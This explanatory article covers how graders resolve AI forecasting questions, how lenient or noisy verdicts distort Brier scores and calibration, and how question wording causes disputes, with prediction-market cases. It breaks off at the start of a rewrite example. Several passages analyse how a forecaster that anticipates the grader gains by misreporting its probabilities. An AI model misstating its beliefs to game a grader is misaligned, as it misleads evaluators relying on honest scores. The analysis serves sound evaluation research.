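# Grading AI-generated forecasts when the grader also interprets the question

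## What a grader decides when a forecast is scored

Researchers who test AI systems use "forecasting" to mean putting a probability on an event before anyone knows whether it will happen. The tester collects the probabilities, waits, and compares them with what happened. Forecasting has become a popular test for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly because a model cannot have memorised an answer that does not exist yet.

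Before a forecast can be scored, a grader, who may be a person or a program, has to resolve the question by deciding whether its outcome is yes, no or void. The grader uses the resolution criteria, the written rules for what counts as the event having happened, by when, and according to which source. Metaculus, a platform that scores forecasters, likens these criteria to a legal contract because forecasters accept them as the terms of their scoring. On Polymarket, where traders bet money on events, a market's title describes the question, but the rules below it determine who gets paid.

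### A launch to a waiting list

Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that a company will release a new AI system by 30 June. On 28 June, the company opens the system only to people on a waiting list. The grader must decide whether this counts as a release.

The grader must decide whether "release" includes access through a waiting list, and must also establish what the company did and when. The facts are easy to establish in this case, so the answer depends on what "release" means. It is no under a strict reading (the narrowest that a reasonable person could defend), which requires that anybody can use the system, and yes under a lenient reading (the most generous that such a person could defend), which accepts the waiting list. An outcome that fails the strict reading but passes the lenient one, as this one does, is a near miss.

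The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For one question it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. For a set of questions it is the average. Lower is better: a perfect forecaster scores 0, one who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. For the 70% forecast:

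- if the grader resolves yes, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09;
- if the grader resolves no, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

The second score is more than five times as bad as the first, even though the forecast and the facts are the same. A rival who had said 30% would get the same two scores in reverse order, so how the grader reads one word also determines which forecaster did better.

Two forecasting questions about the release of OpenAI's GPT-5 differed on whether a waitlist counted. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model* required that anyone be able to access GPT-5, free or through a paid subscription, which a waitlist probably would not satisfy. Struct's *Will GPT-5 be released by June 30*, a copy of a Polymarket question, accepted open rolling waitlist signups but not a closed beta. A launch with an open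 rolling waitlist could therefore have resolved the first question no and the second yes. This is fair to forecasters who have read the rules, because they can give the two questions different probabilities. The problem arises when the rules don't settle a case and the grader decides afterwards how to treat it.

Large sums can depend on such a gap. In *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, Dina (June 2026) reported that traders in a market on a peace deal with Iran could not agree on whether an interim agreement met the contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace.

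The grader can also void the question, removing it from scoring because no fair settlement is possible. Metaculus does this in two ways. It resolves a question as "ambiguous" when the state of the world is too uncertain, for instance because news reports conflict. It resolves a question as "annulled" when the state of the world is clear but the question is unclear, or when events overturned one of the question's assumptions. Metaculus voids such questions for fairness, because if two careful readers interpret a question in different but reasonable ways, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own. The same wording can be settled in one year and voided in another. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) asked the same question about several years, and Metaculus resolved it no for 2024 and yes for 2025, and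 annulled it for 2026.

If the grader voids the waiting-list question, the model gets neither 0.09 nor 0.49, and its average rests on the remaining questions.

### Calibration

One score is weak evidence about a forecaster. An event with a true probability of 70% fails to happen three times in ten, so a single no does not show that 70% was a bad forecast. An evaluator needs many questions to measure calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. The evaluator groups forecasts by their stated probability and counts the yeses in each group. Here is an invented record of 200 forecasts.

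| Stated probability | Questions | Resolved yes | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 30% | 50 | 14 | 28% |
| 70% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 90% | 50 | 41 | 82% |

This forecaster is well calibrated on unlikely events and overconfident about likely ones, according to the grader's verdicts in the third column. If the grader had resolved five near misses in the 70% row as yes instead of no, that row would show perfect calibration.

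Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. If about 30% of all questions resolve yes, someone who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and has told nobody anything. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, therefore split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + uncertainty

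Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group. Refinement measures how far the groups' observed frequencies differ from the overall frequency of yes, so it is high for a forecaster who can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the overall frequency of yes times the overall frequency of no, so it is the same for every forecaster on the same questions. For the table above, the sum is 0.004 − 0.078 + 0.248 = 0.174.

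Two models can rank differently on different parts of the Brier score. On the 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues used, OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 Mini had a slightly lower calibration error than GPT-5 (0.015 against 0.018), but it was worse at separating likely from unlikely events (0.067 against 0.076) and had a worse Brier score overall (0.155 against 0.149). All three parts of the Brier score depend on the observed frequencies, so a change in the grader's verdicts can affect any of them.

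### What a proper scoring rule guarantees

Evaluators like the Brier score because it gives forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) describes scoring as a game between a forecaster and Nature. The forecaster states probabilities, Nature reveals the outcome, and the forecaster receives a penalty that depends on both. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty.

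The proof for the Brier score is short, and *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, includes a version of it. Let *q* be the true probability of a yes and *p* the probability that the forecaster reports. With probability *q* the penalty is (1 − *p*)², and with probability 1 − *q* it is *p*². The expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

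The forecaster can't change the last term. The term before it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. For example, if the true probability is 70%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21, and a report of 90% has an expected score of 0.25.

All this assumes that *q* does not change with the forecaster's choice of *p*. John McCarthy stated the assumption in 1956: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event" (quoted in Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*). The principal is whoever asks for the forecast and awards the score. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail to elicit correct forecasts when a forecast changes the world, as when a prediction of heavy traffic sends drivers down other roads. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues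 (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, simulated simple cases of this problem and found that the resulting predictions were often off by more than 5 to 10%.

A grader can break the assumption without anything in the world changing, because the outcome in the formula is really the grader's verdict. Suppose the launch had a 30% chance of being a full public release, a 40% chance of being a near miss such as a waiting list, and a 30% chance of not happening. Suppose also that the grader sees the forecasts and gives forecasters the benefit of the doubt, resolving near misses as yes for forecasts above 50% and as no for all others. A model that forecasts 70% will then get a yes 70% of the time, and one that forecasts 30% will get a yes 30% of the time. Over many such questions, both models would look perfectly calibrated and average a score of 0.21,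 even though their forecasts contradict each other. If the grader had committed to the strict reading in advance, the model that forecasts 70% would average 0.37.

### Three forms of forecast

How easily a forecast can influence its own grade depends on the form it takes.

When forecasts are probabilities on a yes-or-no question, the grader can decide the outcome without seeing them, because the same outcome applies to every forecast.

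In a free-text forecast, the forecaster supplies the answer as well as the probability. Asked what the company will call its new system, a model might put 50% on "Atlas 2" and 20% on "Atlas Pro", and leave 30% for names it has not thought of. Someone then has to judge whether either answer means the same as the correct one. Giving that job to a language model is called answer matching. If the company announces "Atlas 2 Pro", the matcher could reasonably accept one answer, both or neither. *FutureSim* (2026), a test in which AI agents forecast replayed world events, scores free-text answers with a variant of the Brier score and includes a proof that the variant is strictly proper. The proof assumes that the matcher pairs answers one to one, so it doesn't cover a matcher that accepts both names.

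A long-range prediction in prose, for example that AI systems "will probably run most of the company's research by the early 2030s", has no resolution criteria, so the grader has to invent them, usually when the outcome is already known. It also can't be given a Brier score until somebody turns "probably" into a number. Tighter wording only partly solves the problem. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would be selling cultured meat, with a price limit of $100 for the menu item. Near the end of 2021 it was still unclear what "regularly sell" meant or what counted as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to decide. Longer time frames leave more room for such problems. For example, a news outlet named as the source may have closed by the time anyone needs it.

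### Who does the grading

Only Metaculus administrators can resolve public questions on the platform. Under Metaculus' *Question writing* guide, staff reject a question that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they think it important enough. For some of the most important questions, the criteria name a Resolution Council, a person or group with the authority to decide the resolution.

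Polymarket resolves most of its markets through a procedure that can end in a vote. Anyone can propose an outcome by putting down a deposit, typically $750, which they lose if they are wrong. The proposal stands unless someone objects within two hours. One objection starts a new round, and a second sends the question to holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, who vote after a day or two of debate. A disputed market takes four to six days to resolve. Markets on whether a price will go up or down skip the procedure because a fixed data feed supplies the two prices to compare, which leaves nothing to interpret.

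Forecasters sometimes grade themselves. Metaculus lets users write private questions and resolve them whenever they like, and keeps the results out of their public scores. Self-graders know better than anyone what they meant by the question, but they also have the most to gain from remembering it in a way that favors their forecast.

The newest graders are language models. Bosse and colleagues, at the forecasting company FutureSearch, had three copies of an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro search the web for the outcome of each of their 1,499 questions. Where the three disagreed, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave a further opinion. The automated verdicts were right about 95% of the time. An expert who checked 100 of them took about 13 minutes on each, even with AI assistance, so checking the whole set would have taken about 325 hours, or eight working weeks.

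Evaluators need sets of that size because each question yields only one outcome. By the standard formula for sampling error, about 84 questions are needed at the 70% level for a gap of ten percentage points between the stated probability and the observed frequency to equal two standard errors. A table with ten levels would need hundreds of questions.

The outcomes are also slow to arrive. Bosse and colleagues wrote their questions in the autumn of 2025 and could not resolve the full set until January 2026. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that waiting for events can take months or years. Developers want to compare new models at once, so many researchers run backtests on questions whose outcomes they already know. This removes the wait, but a grader must still judge every free-text answer from every model. If the five combinations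 of models that Bosse and colleagues compared had each given one free-text answer per question, a grader would have had to judge about 7,500 answers instead of 1,499 outcomes.

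## How a lenient reading changes calibration and accuracy scores

Anyone who grades thousands of forecasts will misgrade some, and the effect on the reported score depends on the direction of the errors. The false-credit rate, *a*, is the share of wrong forecasts that the grader counts as right. The false-denial rate, *b*, is the share of right forecasts that the grader counts as wrong. A free-text forecast is right if it names the correct answer. For this purpose, a probability forecast is right if it gave the actual outcome more than a 50% chance, so a forecast of 10% is right when the outcome is no.

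### The false-credit formula

Suppose a share *r* of the forecasts is truly right. The grader accepts all of these except the share *b*, and also accepts a share *a* of the rest. The share that the grader reports as right is therefore

observed share = *r*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *r*)*a*

Epidemiologists have long used this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers. In the paper's example, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If half of a model's answers are right, the share reported as right is 0.45 + 0.15, or 60%. If 95% are right, the reported share is 87%. The errors cancel only when *r* equals *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is 75% here. The reported share is too high below that level and too low above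 it.

A lenient grader marks many wrong forecasts as right (a high *a*) and few right forecasts as wrong (a *b* close to zero). This moves the crossing point, where measured accuracy equals true accuracy, towards 100%, so almost every forecaster looks better than it is. Model judges can be very lenient. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested them on feedback about student programs and found that they accepted over 96% of valid outputs but caught under 25% of invalid ones.

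Leniency also narrows the gap between forecasters' accuracy scores. If the grader credits half of all misses and never marks a correct forecast wrong, a forecaster who is right 40% of the time scores 70%, and one who is right 90% of the time scores 95%, so the gap shrinks from 50 points to 25. The better forecaster still scores higher, as long as the grader's two error rates are the same for both forecasters and add up to less than 1.

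If the grader's error rates differ between forecasters, their ranking can reverse. For example, if one forecaster is right 80% of the time and another 75%, and the grader credits a tenth of the first one's misses and half of the second's, their measured accuracies are 82% and 87.5%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal between two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but two language models acting as judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, because both were much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's answers than in Qwen's. Correcting both models' results with a single shared pair of error rates made the estimates worse, putting Gemma 33 and 22 points behind.

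### Crediting half the misses

If a forecaster makes 200 forecasts of 90% and 160 are right, the forecaster is overconfident by ten percentage points. That gap is almost five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be bad luck. But if 20 of the 40 misses are near misses, like the launch to a waiting list, and the grader resolves them yes, the observed share becomes 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated.

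The Brier score improves as well. At 90%, each yes costs 0.01 and each no costs 0.81:

- before the change, (160 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.81) / 200 = 0.170;
- after it, (180 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.81) / 200 = 0.090.

By changing one verdict in ten, the grader has nearly halved the score.

The same leniency makes a perfectly calibrated forecaster look underconfident. Suppose 200 forecasts made at 90% confidence produce 180 hits and 20 misses. Crediting ten of the misses raises the total to 190 hits, or 95%. The forecaster's Brier score still improves, from 0.090 to 0.050.

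The two measures diverge because the Brier score includes more than calibration. With only one group of forecasts, the term for differences between groups is zero, so the score is the calibration error plus the uncertainty. If *p* is the stated probability and *s* is the observed frequency of yes, the score is (*p* − *s*)² + *s*(1 − *s*).

| Truly right | Misses credited | Observed | Calibration error | Uncertainty | Brier score |
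|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | none | 80% | 0.0100 | 0.1600 | 0.170 |
| 80% | half | 90% | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.090 |
| 90% | none | 90% | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.090 |
| 90% | half | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.050 |

The uncertainty term in the Brier score is supposed to depend only on the questions, but a grader who changes noes to yeses changes it too. Here the change makes the questions look easier than they were, which improves the score by more than the small loss in calibration worsens it. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* lists as a misconception the belief that a low Brier score indicates good calibration, because the score also depends on the underlying probabilities of the events.

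The two middle rows of the table are identical from the third column on, so an evaluator who has only the forecasts and the verdicts can't distinguish an overconfident forecaster with a lenient grader from a good forecaster with a strict one. Someone has to look at the misses to tell which it is.

### Leniency towards yes and leniency towards the forecaster

For a 90% forecast, a grader who is lenient toward the event and one who is lenient toward the forecaster both lean toward resolving the question as yes. At low probabilities, the first still leans toward yes, but the second leans toward no.

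A forecaster makes 200 forecasts of 10%, and 40 resolve yes. This mirrors the first record, in that the forecaster leaned no and was right 160 times. A grader who is lenient towards yes will find near misses among the 160 noes. If the grader counts 20 of them as yeses, the observed frequency rises from 20% to 30%, further from the stated 10%. A grader who is lenient towards the forecaster will instead look for a technicality that disqualifies some of the 40 events that did happen, such as an announcement made by a subsidiary. That grader is reading the question strictly, but would have read it generously if the forecast had been 90%.

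| Forecasts | Grading | Resolved yes | Observed frequency | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at 90% | as written | 160 | 80% | 0.170 |
| 200 at 90% | either kind of leniency | 180 | 90% | 0.090 |
| 200 at 10% | as written | 40 | 20% | 0.170 |
| 200 at 10% | lenient towards yes | 60 | 30% | 0.250 |
| 200 at 10% | lenient towards the forecaster | 20 | 10% | 0.090 |

For a forecaster with both sets of questions, leniency towards yes leaves the overall Brier score at 0.170, because the improvement on the 90% forecasts cancels the worsening on the 10% forecasts. This leniency is still visible in the calibration table, where the observed frequencies rise in both rows. Leniency towards the forecaster cuts the overall score to 0.090 and makes calibration perfect in both rows, so the table shows no sign of it.

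Changing a verdict from no to yes moves the squared error of a forecast *p* from *p*² to (1 − *p*)², a difference of 1 − 2*p*. Averaged over all the near misses in any set of questions, the difference is 1 minus twice the average forecast on them. Leniency towards yes therefore lowers a forecaster's squared error if their forecasts on the near misses average above 50%, and raises it if they average below.

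Most forecasting questions resolve no. In the set that Bosse and colleagues used, 1,058 of 1,499 did. On such a set, a grader who is lenient about resolving questions yes will mostly hurt forecasters who gave low probabilities, including those who were right to. An unusually strict reading also skews scores, by favoring forecasters who habitually say that nothing will happen. Any fixed reading, strict or lenient, has the advantage of applying equally to every forecaster.

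### Random errors make a good forecaster look overconfident

Graders also make errors unrelated to leniency, such as misreading a date or confusing announcements about two different products. Even if these errors are equally likely to turn a yes into a no and a no into a yes, they lower a confident forecaster's accuracy score, because it has many more right forecasts that can be marked wrong than wrong ones that can be marked right.

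Suppose a forecaster says 97% and is right 97% of the time, and the grader flips 4% of the outcomes at random. Then *a* and *b* are both 0.04, and the observed share is

0.97 × 0.96 + 0.03 × 0.04 = 0.932

The forecaster now looks overconfident by almost four percentage points, and its Brier score has more than doubled, from 0.029 to 0.064. More than half of its apparent misses are the grader's mistakes. Random errors pull observed frequencies towards 50%, so events forecast at 3% appear to happen nearly 7% of the time, while the observed frequency for 50% forecasts doesn't change.

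Flipped outcomes can also change which forecaster scores better. A rival who says 93% on the same questions is underconfident and rightly loses, scoring 0.031 to the first forecaster's 0.029 (lower is better). With the flipped outcomes, the rival wins, 0.063 to 0.064.

The logarithmic score, another common proper scoring rule, is more sensitive. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the recorded outcome. A forecast of 99.9% on a mislabelled question costs 6.9, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 1. Paleka and colleagues work out what this does to incentives in a simple model, in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the grader flips a fixed share *η* of the outcomes. A forecaster who always reports the true probability has an expected penalty of ½ + *η*. One who does the same but never goes below a floor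 *t* or above 1 − *t* can do better, and the best floor is

*t* = 2*η* / (1 + 2*η*)

With 4% of outcomes flipped, the floor is 7.4%, so the forecaster should never report more than 92.6%, however sure it is. The average gain is small, about 0.003 on a penalty of 0.54, but all of it comes from misreporting the forecasts the forecaster was most sure of. Error rates of this size are realistic, since Paleka and colleagues cite 1 to 5% for one automated method of resolving questions.

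Forecasters of continuous quantities face the same problem when their measurements are noisy. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) gives the general result that noise in the data used to check forecasts makes a scoring rule favor more dispersed ones. Its remedy is to pass each forecast through the same noise before scoring it. In the example above, the evaluator would score the 97% forecast as if it were 93.2%, and the forecaster would again do best by reporting the truth. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) also warns that an evaluator can pick the wrong forecast as the best if the ranking depends on which observations serve as the reference.

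Errors from carelessness and leniency can cancel out in a calibration table. Suppose a forecaster makes 200 forecasts at 90% and gets 180 right, but the grader wrongly marks seven of the hits as misses and seven of the misses as hits. The total is still 180, so the calibration table looks perfect even though 14 verdicts are wrong.

### What can be recovered when the error rates are known

In *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, Hanada and Futami (2026) study calibration when the only available outcomes come from fallible graders, such as doctors who label scans. They assume that a grader's chance of error depends only on the true outcome. The observed frequency at each stated probability is then a straight-line function of the true frequency, as in the false-credit formula, and the measured calibration error is generally biased. Adding questions, averaging several graders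 or taking a majority vote does not generally remove the bias.

A majority vote can still greatly reduce grading error. If three graders each err on 4% of questions, independently of one another, the majority is wrong on only about 0.5%. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because three copies of one language model may well share a misreading of the rules and so make the same errors.

If the evaluator knows *a* and *b*, the straight line can be inverted:

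true frequency = (observed frequency − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

For the 97% forecaster, this gives (0.9324 − 0.04) / 0.92 = 0.97, where *a* is the chance that a true no becomes a yes and *b* is the chance that a true yes becomes a no. Hanada and Futami also show that one can estimate these rates without knowing any correct answers, from the pattern of agreement among three or more graders, if the graders' errors are independent given the true outcome.

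Their experiments show that adjusting a model's probabilities to fit past verdicts can make its calibration worse when some verdicts are wrong. They took predictors trained on four public datasets, simulated graders who sometimes flipped the labels, and recalibrated the predictors to the graders' average labels with three standard methods. Calibration against the true labels got worse in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and method. On a dataset of mortgage applications, one method raised the calibration error from 6.4 percentage points to 11.4, but lowered it to 0.8 when it used corrected labels. Similarly, if a forecaster is right 90% of the time but lenient verdicts make it appear right 95% of the time, a developer who trusted those verdicts would raise its forecasts to 95% and make it overconfident.

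Scores can be corrected too. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, build a score from the grader's verdict and the two error rates. They prove that its expected value equals the score the true outcome would have given, so it is still strictly proper. For a forecast of 97% with 4% of outcomes flipped, their version of the Brier score is −0.040 after a yes and 0.982 after a no. These values look strange individually, but over the verdicts this grader would record they average 0.029, the same as the score on the true outcomes. The corrected score has higher variance, which grows without limit as the sum of the error rates approaches 1, where the verdict carries no information about the outcome.

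All of this requires only the average error rate within each group of forecasts, as *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out for a related measure. Estimating that rate is much easier than finding out which particular verdicts are wrong.

The most important condition is Hanada and Futami's assumption that errors do not depend on the forecast. Leniency towards yes can satisfy it if the grader accepts the same share of near misses at every forecast probability, but leniency towards the forecaster can't, because the grader changes noes to yeses when the forecast is 90% and yeses to noes when it is 10%. Correcting the whole table with a single pair of error rates will then give the wrong answer, so an evaluator needs separate rates for each probability level, with enough checked verdicts at each to estimate them.

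### Voiding only the misses

A grader can improve a forecaster's scores by voiding misses, even without counting any of them as hits. Suppose the grader voids 20 of the 40 misses in the original record of 200 forecasts at 90%, because the wording was unclear, and keeps all 160 hits. The share of hits rises from 80% to 89% (160 of 180), and the Brier score falls from 0.170 to 0.099. Voiding two more misses would bring the share to 90%.

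Each of those decisions may be defensible by itself, but nobody applied the same test to the hits. If half of the 200 questions were worded that unclearly, an even-handed grader would have voided about 80 hits along with the 20 misses, and the forecaster would still have been right 80% of the time. A grader can void only misses without meaning to cheat, because people seldom reread the rules of a question that turned out as they expected, and forecasters complain about the questions they got wrong.

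A similar problem in medical research is called partial verification bias. It arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis with an invasive procedure mainly in patients who tested positive. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, leaving out the patients who didn't have the procedure makes the test look better than it is at detecting disease and worse than it is at identifying healthy people.

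It is safer to annul questions for reasons unrelated to who was right. In the system that Bosse and colleagues built, all five annulled questions were ones on which the first three graders had disagreed, although a check of 100 verdicts found two other questions that the system should have annulled.

### When the verdict follows the forecast

The discussion so far assumes that the forecaster reports a number without accounting for the grader's behavior. A forecaster that has information about how the grader behaves, or has learned it from past scores, can improve its score by adjusting the number.

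A forecaster might be given 100 cases that it can't tell apart. The event clearly happens in 50 of them and clearly doesn't in 30, and the other 20 are doubtful. If the grader splits the doubtful cases evenly, 60 cases resolve yes and the best forecast is 60%. If the grader instead sees the forecast and settles every doubtful case the way the forecaster leaned, 70 cases resolve yes when the forecast is above 50%, and 50 do when it is below.

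| Report | Expected Brier score, doubtful cases split evenly | Expected Brier score, doubtful cases follow the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.22 |

Every report scores better with the lenient grader, and the best report is now 70%. A forecaster who believes 60% and reports it scores 0.01 worse per question than one who reports 70%. If the rules had adopted the lenient reading from the start, 70% would have been the honest answer. Here, 70% becomes accurate only because the forecaster picks a side, so a proper scoring rule no longer guarantees that honest reports get the best expected score.

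The grader need not be so blatant. Suppose it treats the forecast as a piece of evidence, and resolves a doubtful case yes with a probability equal to the forecast. A report of *p* then gets a yes with probability 0.5 + 0.2*p*, and the expected Brier score works out as

0.6*p*² − 0.8*p* + 0.5

This score is lowest at *p* = 66.7%, but a forecaster who reports 66.7% will get a yes verdict only 63.3% of the time. The only report that matches its own rate of yes verdicts is 62.5%, and it scores slightly worse (0.2344 against 0.2333). The best-scoring report therefore misstates both the probability of the event and, by a few points, the probability of a yes verdict.

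Oesterheld and colleagues call a report a fixed point if it equals the probability of the event once the report has been made. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are situations in which the only fixed point is not the best report, and that under fairly mild conditions a best report short of complete certainty is almost never a fixed point. They also bound the gap between the best report and the resulting probability, which can be larger when the outcome responds more strongly to the forecast. For the Brier score on a yes-or-no question, this gap is the strength of the response times the report's distance from 50%. In the example, that is 0.2 × 16.7 points, so the best report is 3.3 points more extreme than the resulting probability.

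Other scoring rules can reduce the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence, an evaluator can design rules whose best reports come as close to a fixed point as desired. They prove this is impossible with more than two possible outcomes. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) constructs a simple class of rules that deters experts from manipulating yes-or-no outcomes.

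That work is about forecasts that change the world, where a fixed point is at least a true statement about what will happen. It helps less with a biased grader. In the table above, 70% is already a fixed point, because the grader resolves 70 of the 100 cases as yes. A more sophisticated scoring rule would only make the forecaster better at predicting the grader. Having the grader settle the doubtful cases without seeing the forecast would restore the guarantee. Voiding all 20 doubtful cases would also restore it, though the best report would then be 50 out of 80, or 62.5%.

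Most measurements of how far people lean toward a result they have already seen come from medicine. Radiologists call it diagnostic review bias when the person who establishes the true diagnosis already knows the result of the test being studied. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that a positive test may lead that person to search the scans more carefully for disease. Similarly, a grader who has seen a forecast of 90% might run a few more searches before resolving the question as no.

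Researchers have estimated assessor bias by comparing clinical trials whose assessors knew who received the treatment with trials whose assessors didn't. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that when assessors knew, trials exaggerated the benefit for yes-or-no outcomes that depend on judgement, with odds ratios about 36% lower on average (95% interval 4% to 57%). That estimate comes from a single study of many trials. When the reviewers pooled outcomes that need judgement with outcomes that don't, the difference was negligible. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later review with 1,579 trials in its analysis of yes-or-no outcomes, also found signs of exaggeration but rated the evidence as low certainty. It gave a moderate certainty rating to evidence from three studies that compared both kinds of assessor within the same trials, which also suggested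 exaggeration. A grader who decides whether a waiting list counts as a release is making the kind of judgement that went wrong in those trials, while one who compares a share price with a threshold has little room for bias.

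## Writing the question so that little is left to interpret

An evaluator can remove much of the grader's discretion before any forecaster sees a question. One sentence saying who must have access would have settled how to grade the launch to a waiting list.

### The parts of a resolvable question

The table shows what the waiting-list question left open, and one possible rule for each gap.

| Part | Left open | A rule that closes the gap |
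|---|---|---|
| Terms | What "release" means | Anyone in at least one country can start using the system at once, free or paid, without an invitation |
| Threshold | How much of the system must be available | The full model counts, but a smaller model under the same name does not |
| Actor | Whether a partner's launch counts | The company or a subsidiary must provide the access |
| Deadline and time zone | When 30 June ends | Access must open before midnight at the end of 30 June, Pacific time |
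| Source | Where the grader looks | The company's release notes |
| If the source fails | What the grader does next | Use reports by Reuters or the Associated Press, and void the question if they don't settle it by 31 July |

Decision analysts check a question's wording with the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who knew every fact about the future could answer it without asking the writer what it means. The original waiting-list question fails because a clairvoyant would know exactly who got access and when, but not whether that counted as a release.

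A question can pass this test and still be hard to resolve, because graders have to rely on published evidence. Traders bet about $12 million on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026, a question a clairvoyant would have little trouble answering. According to Devor's Barron's article, *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (2026), Trump told reporters that the two had spoken, but Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed it. Polymarket declared that there was no "consensus of credible reporting", and the market resolved to "no". The question writer therefore also has to ask whether the named source will publish the answer, and by what date.

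### How wording fails

Traders bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit in public between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. The BBC and the New York Post called this a suit, and the market at first resolved yes, according to *When prediction markets fail*, a newsletter article from the investment firm a16z crypto. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) recounts the objection that the outfit lacked a tie and wasn't a matching set. The final verdict was no. The rules didn't define "suit", and further evidence would not have helped because both sides had seen the same photographs.

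A Polymarket question asked whether Strategy, a company known for buying bitcoin and formerly called MicroStrategy, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reports that the company sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May, before the cutoff of 11:59 pm Eastern time, and disclosed the sale on 1 June. The answer is yes if the trade date counts, but no if the public had to know by the deadline. Polymarket added a note on 1 June that later confirmation did not qualify, and The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power then went to no. Nobody doubted the sale itself, since versions of the question with deadlines in June and December resolved yes without dispute. One more sentence in the question would have prevented the dispute, though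 it could have delayed the resolution by up to a month: "A sale counts by its trade date if the company discloses it by 30 June."

Thresholds cause trouble even when the rules define them. About $57 million depended on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" at the 2026 Super Bowl. She appeared briefly in the halftime show, dancing and mouthing lyrics without a microphone. The law firm Steptoe compared how two platforms settled the question. Polymarket resolved it as yes. Kalshi's rules said that dancing or appearing on stage without singing or playing an instrument was not a performance, but it remained unclear whether she had sung. Kalshi used a clause that lets it settle ambiguous cases at its own discretion, and paid out at the last traded price, 26 cents for yes and 74 cents for no.

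That settlement may be a tolerable way to divide money, but it ruins a forecast score. If an evaluator records 0.26 as the outcome, a forecaster who said 26% gets a perfect Brier score of 0, and the easiest way to arrive at 26% was to copy the market. A forecaster who said 90% scores 0.41, but would have scored 0.01 under Polymarket's verdict. An evaluator who takes questions from Kalshi should void this one.

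A question can also be unclear about who has to act. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026) describes a bet on a cease-fire between Israel and Hezbollah. Israel reached a truce with the Lebanese government instead, and some traders argued that this counted as a deal with Hezbollah.

The a16z crypto article describes prediction markets that ran into trouble because of the source used to settle them. One contract on the end of a US government shutdown relied on the website of the Office of Personnel Management. Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website didn't show it until the 13th, so traders who had correctly predicted the 12th lost. Another contract relied on an online map of the war in Ukraine that someone allegedly edited to change the result. In Venezuela's presidential election, the official source and most outside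 observers disagreed about who had won, and the market's rules did not make clear enough which to follow.

Questions about AI can also leave the source open to interpretation. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a study of language models that bet on Kalshi, excluded a market based on a ranking of AI models. Several leaderboards could have served as the source, and they can disagree on a given day, so the outcome would have depended on which one the operator chose.

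### A clean rewrite and what it costs

The suit question could have read as follows:

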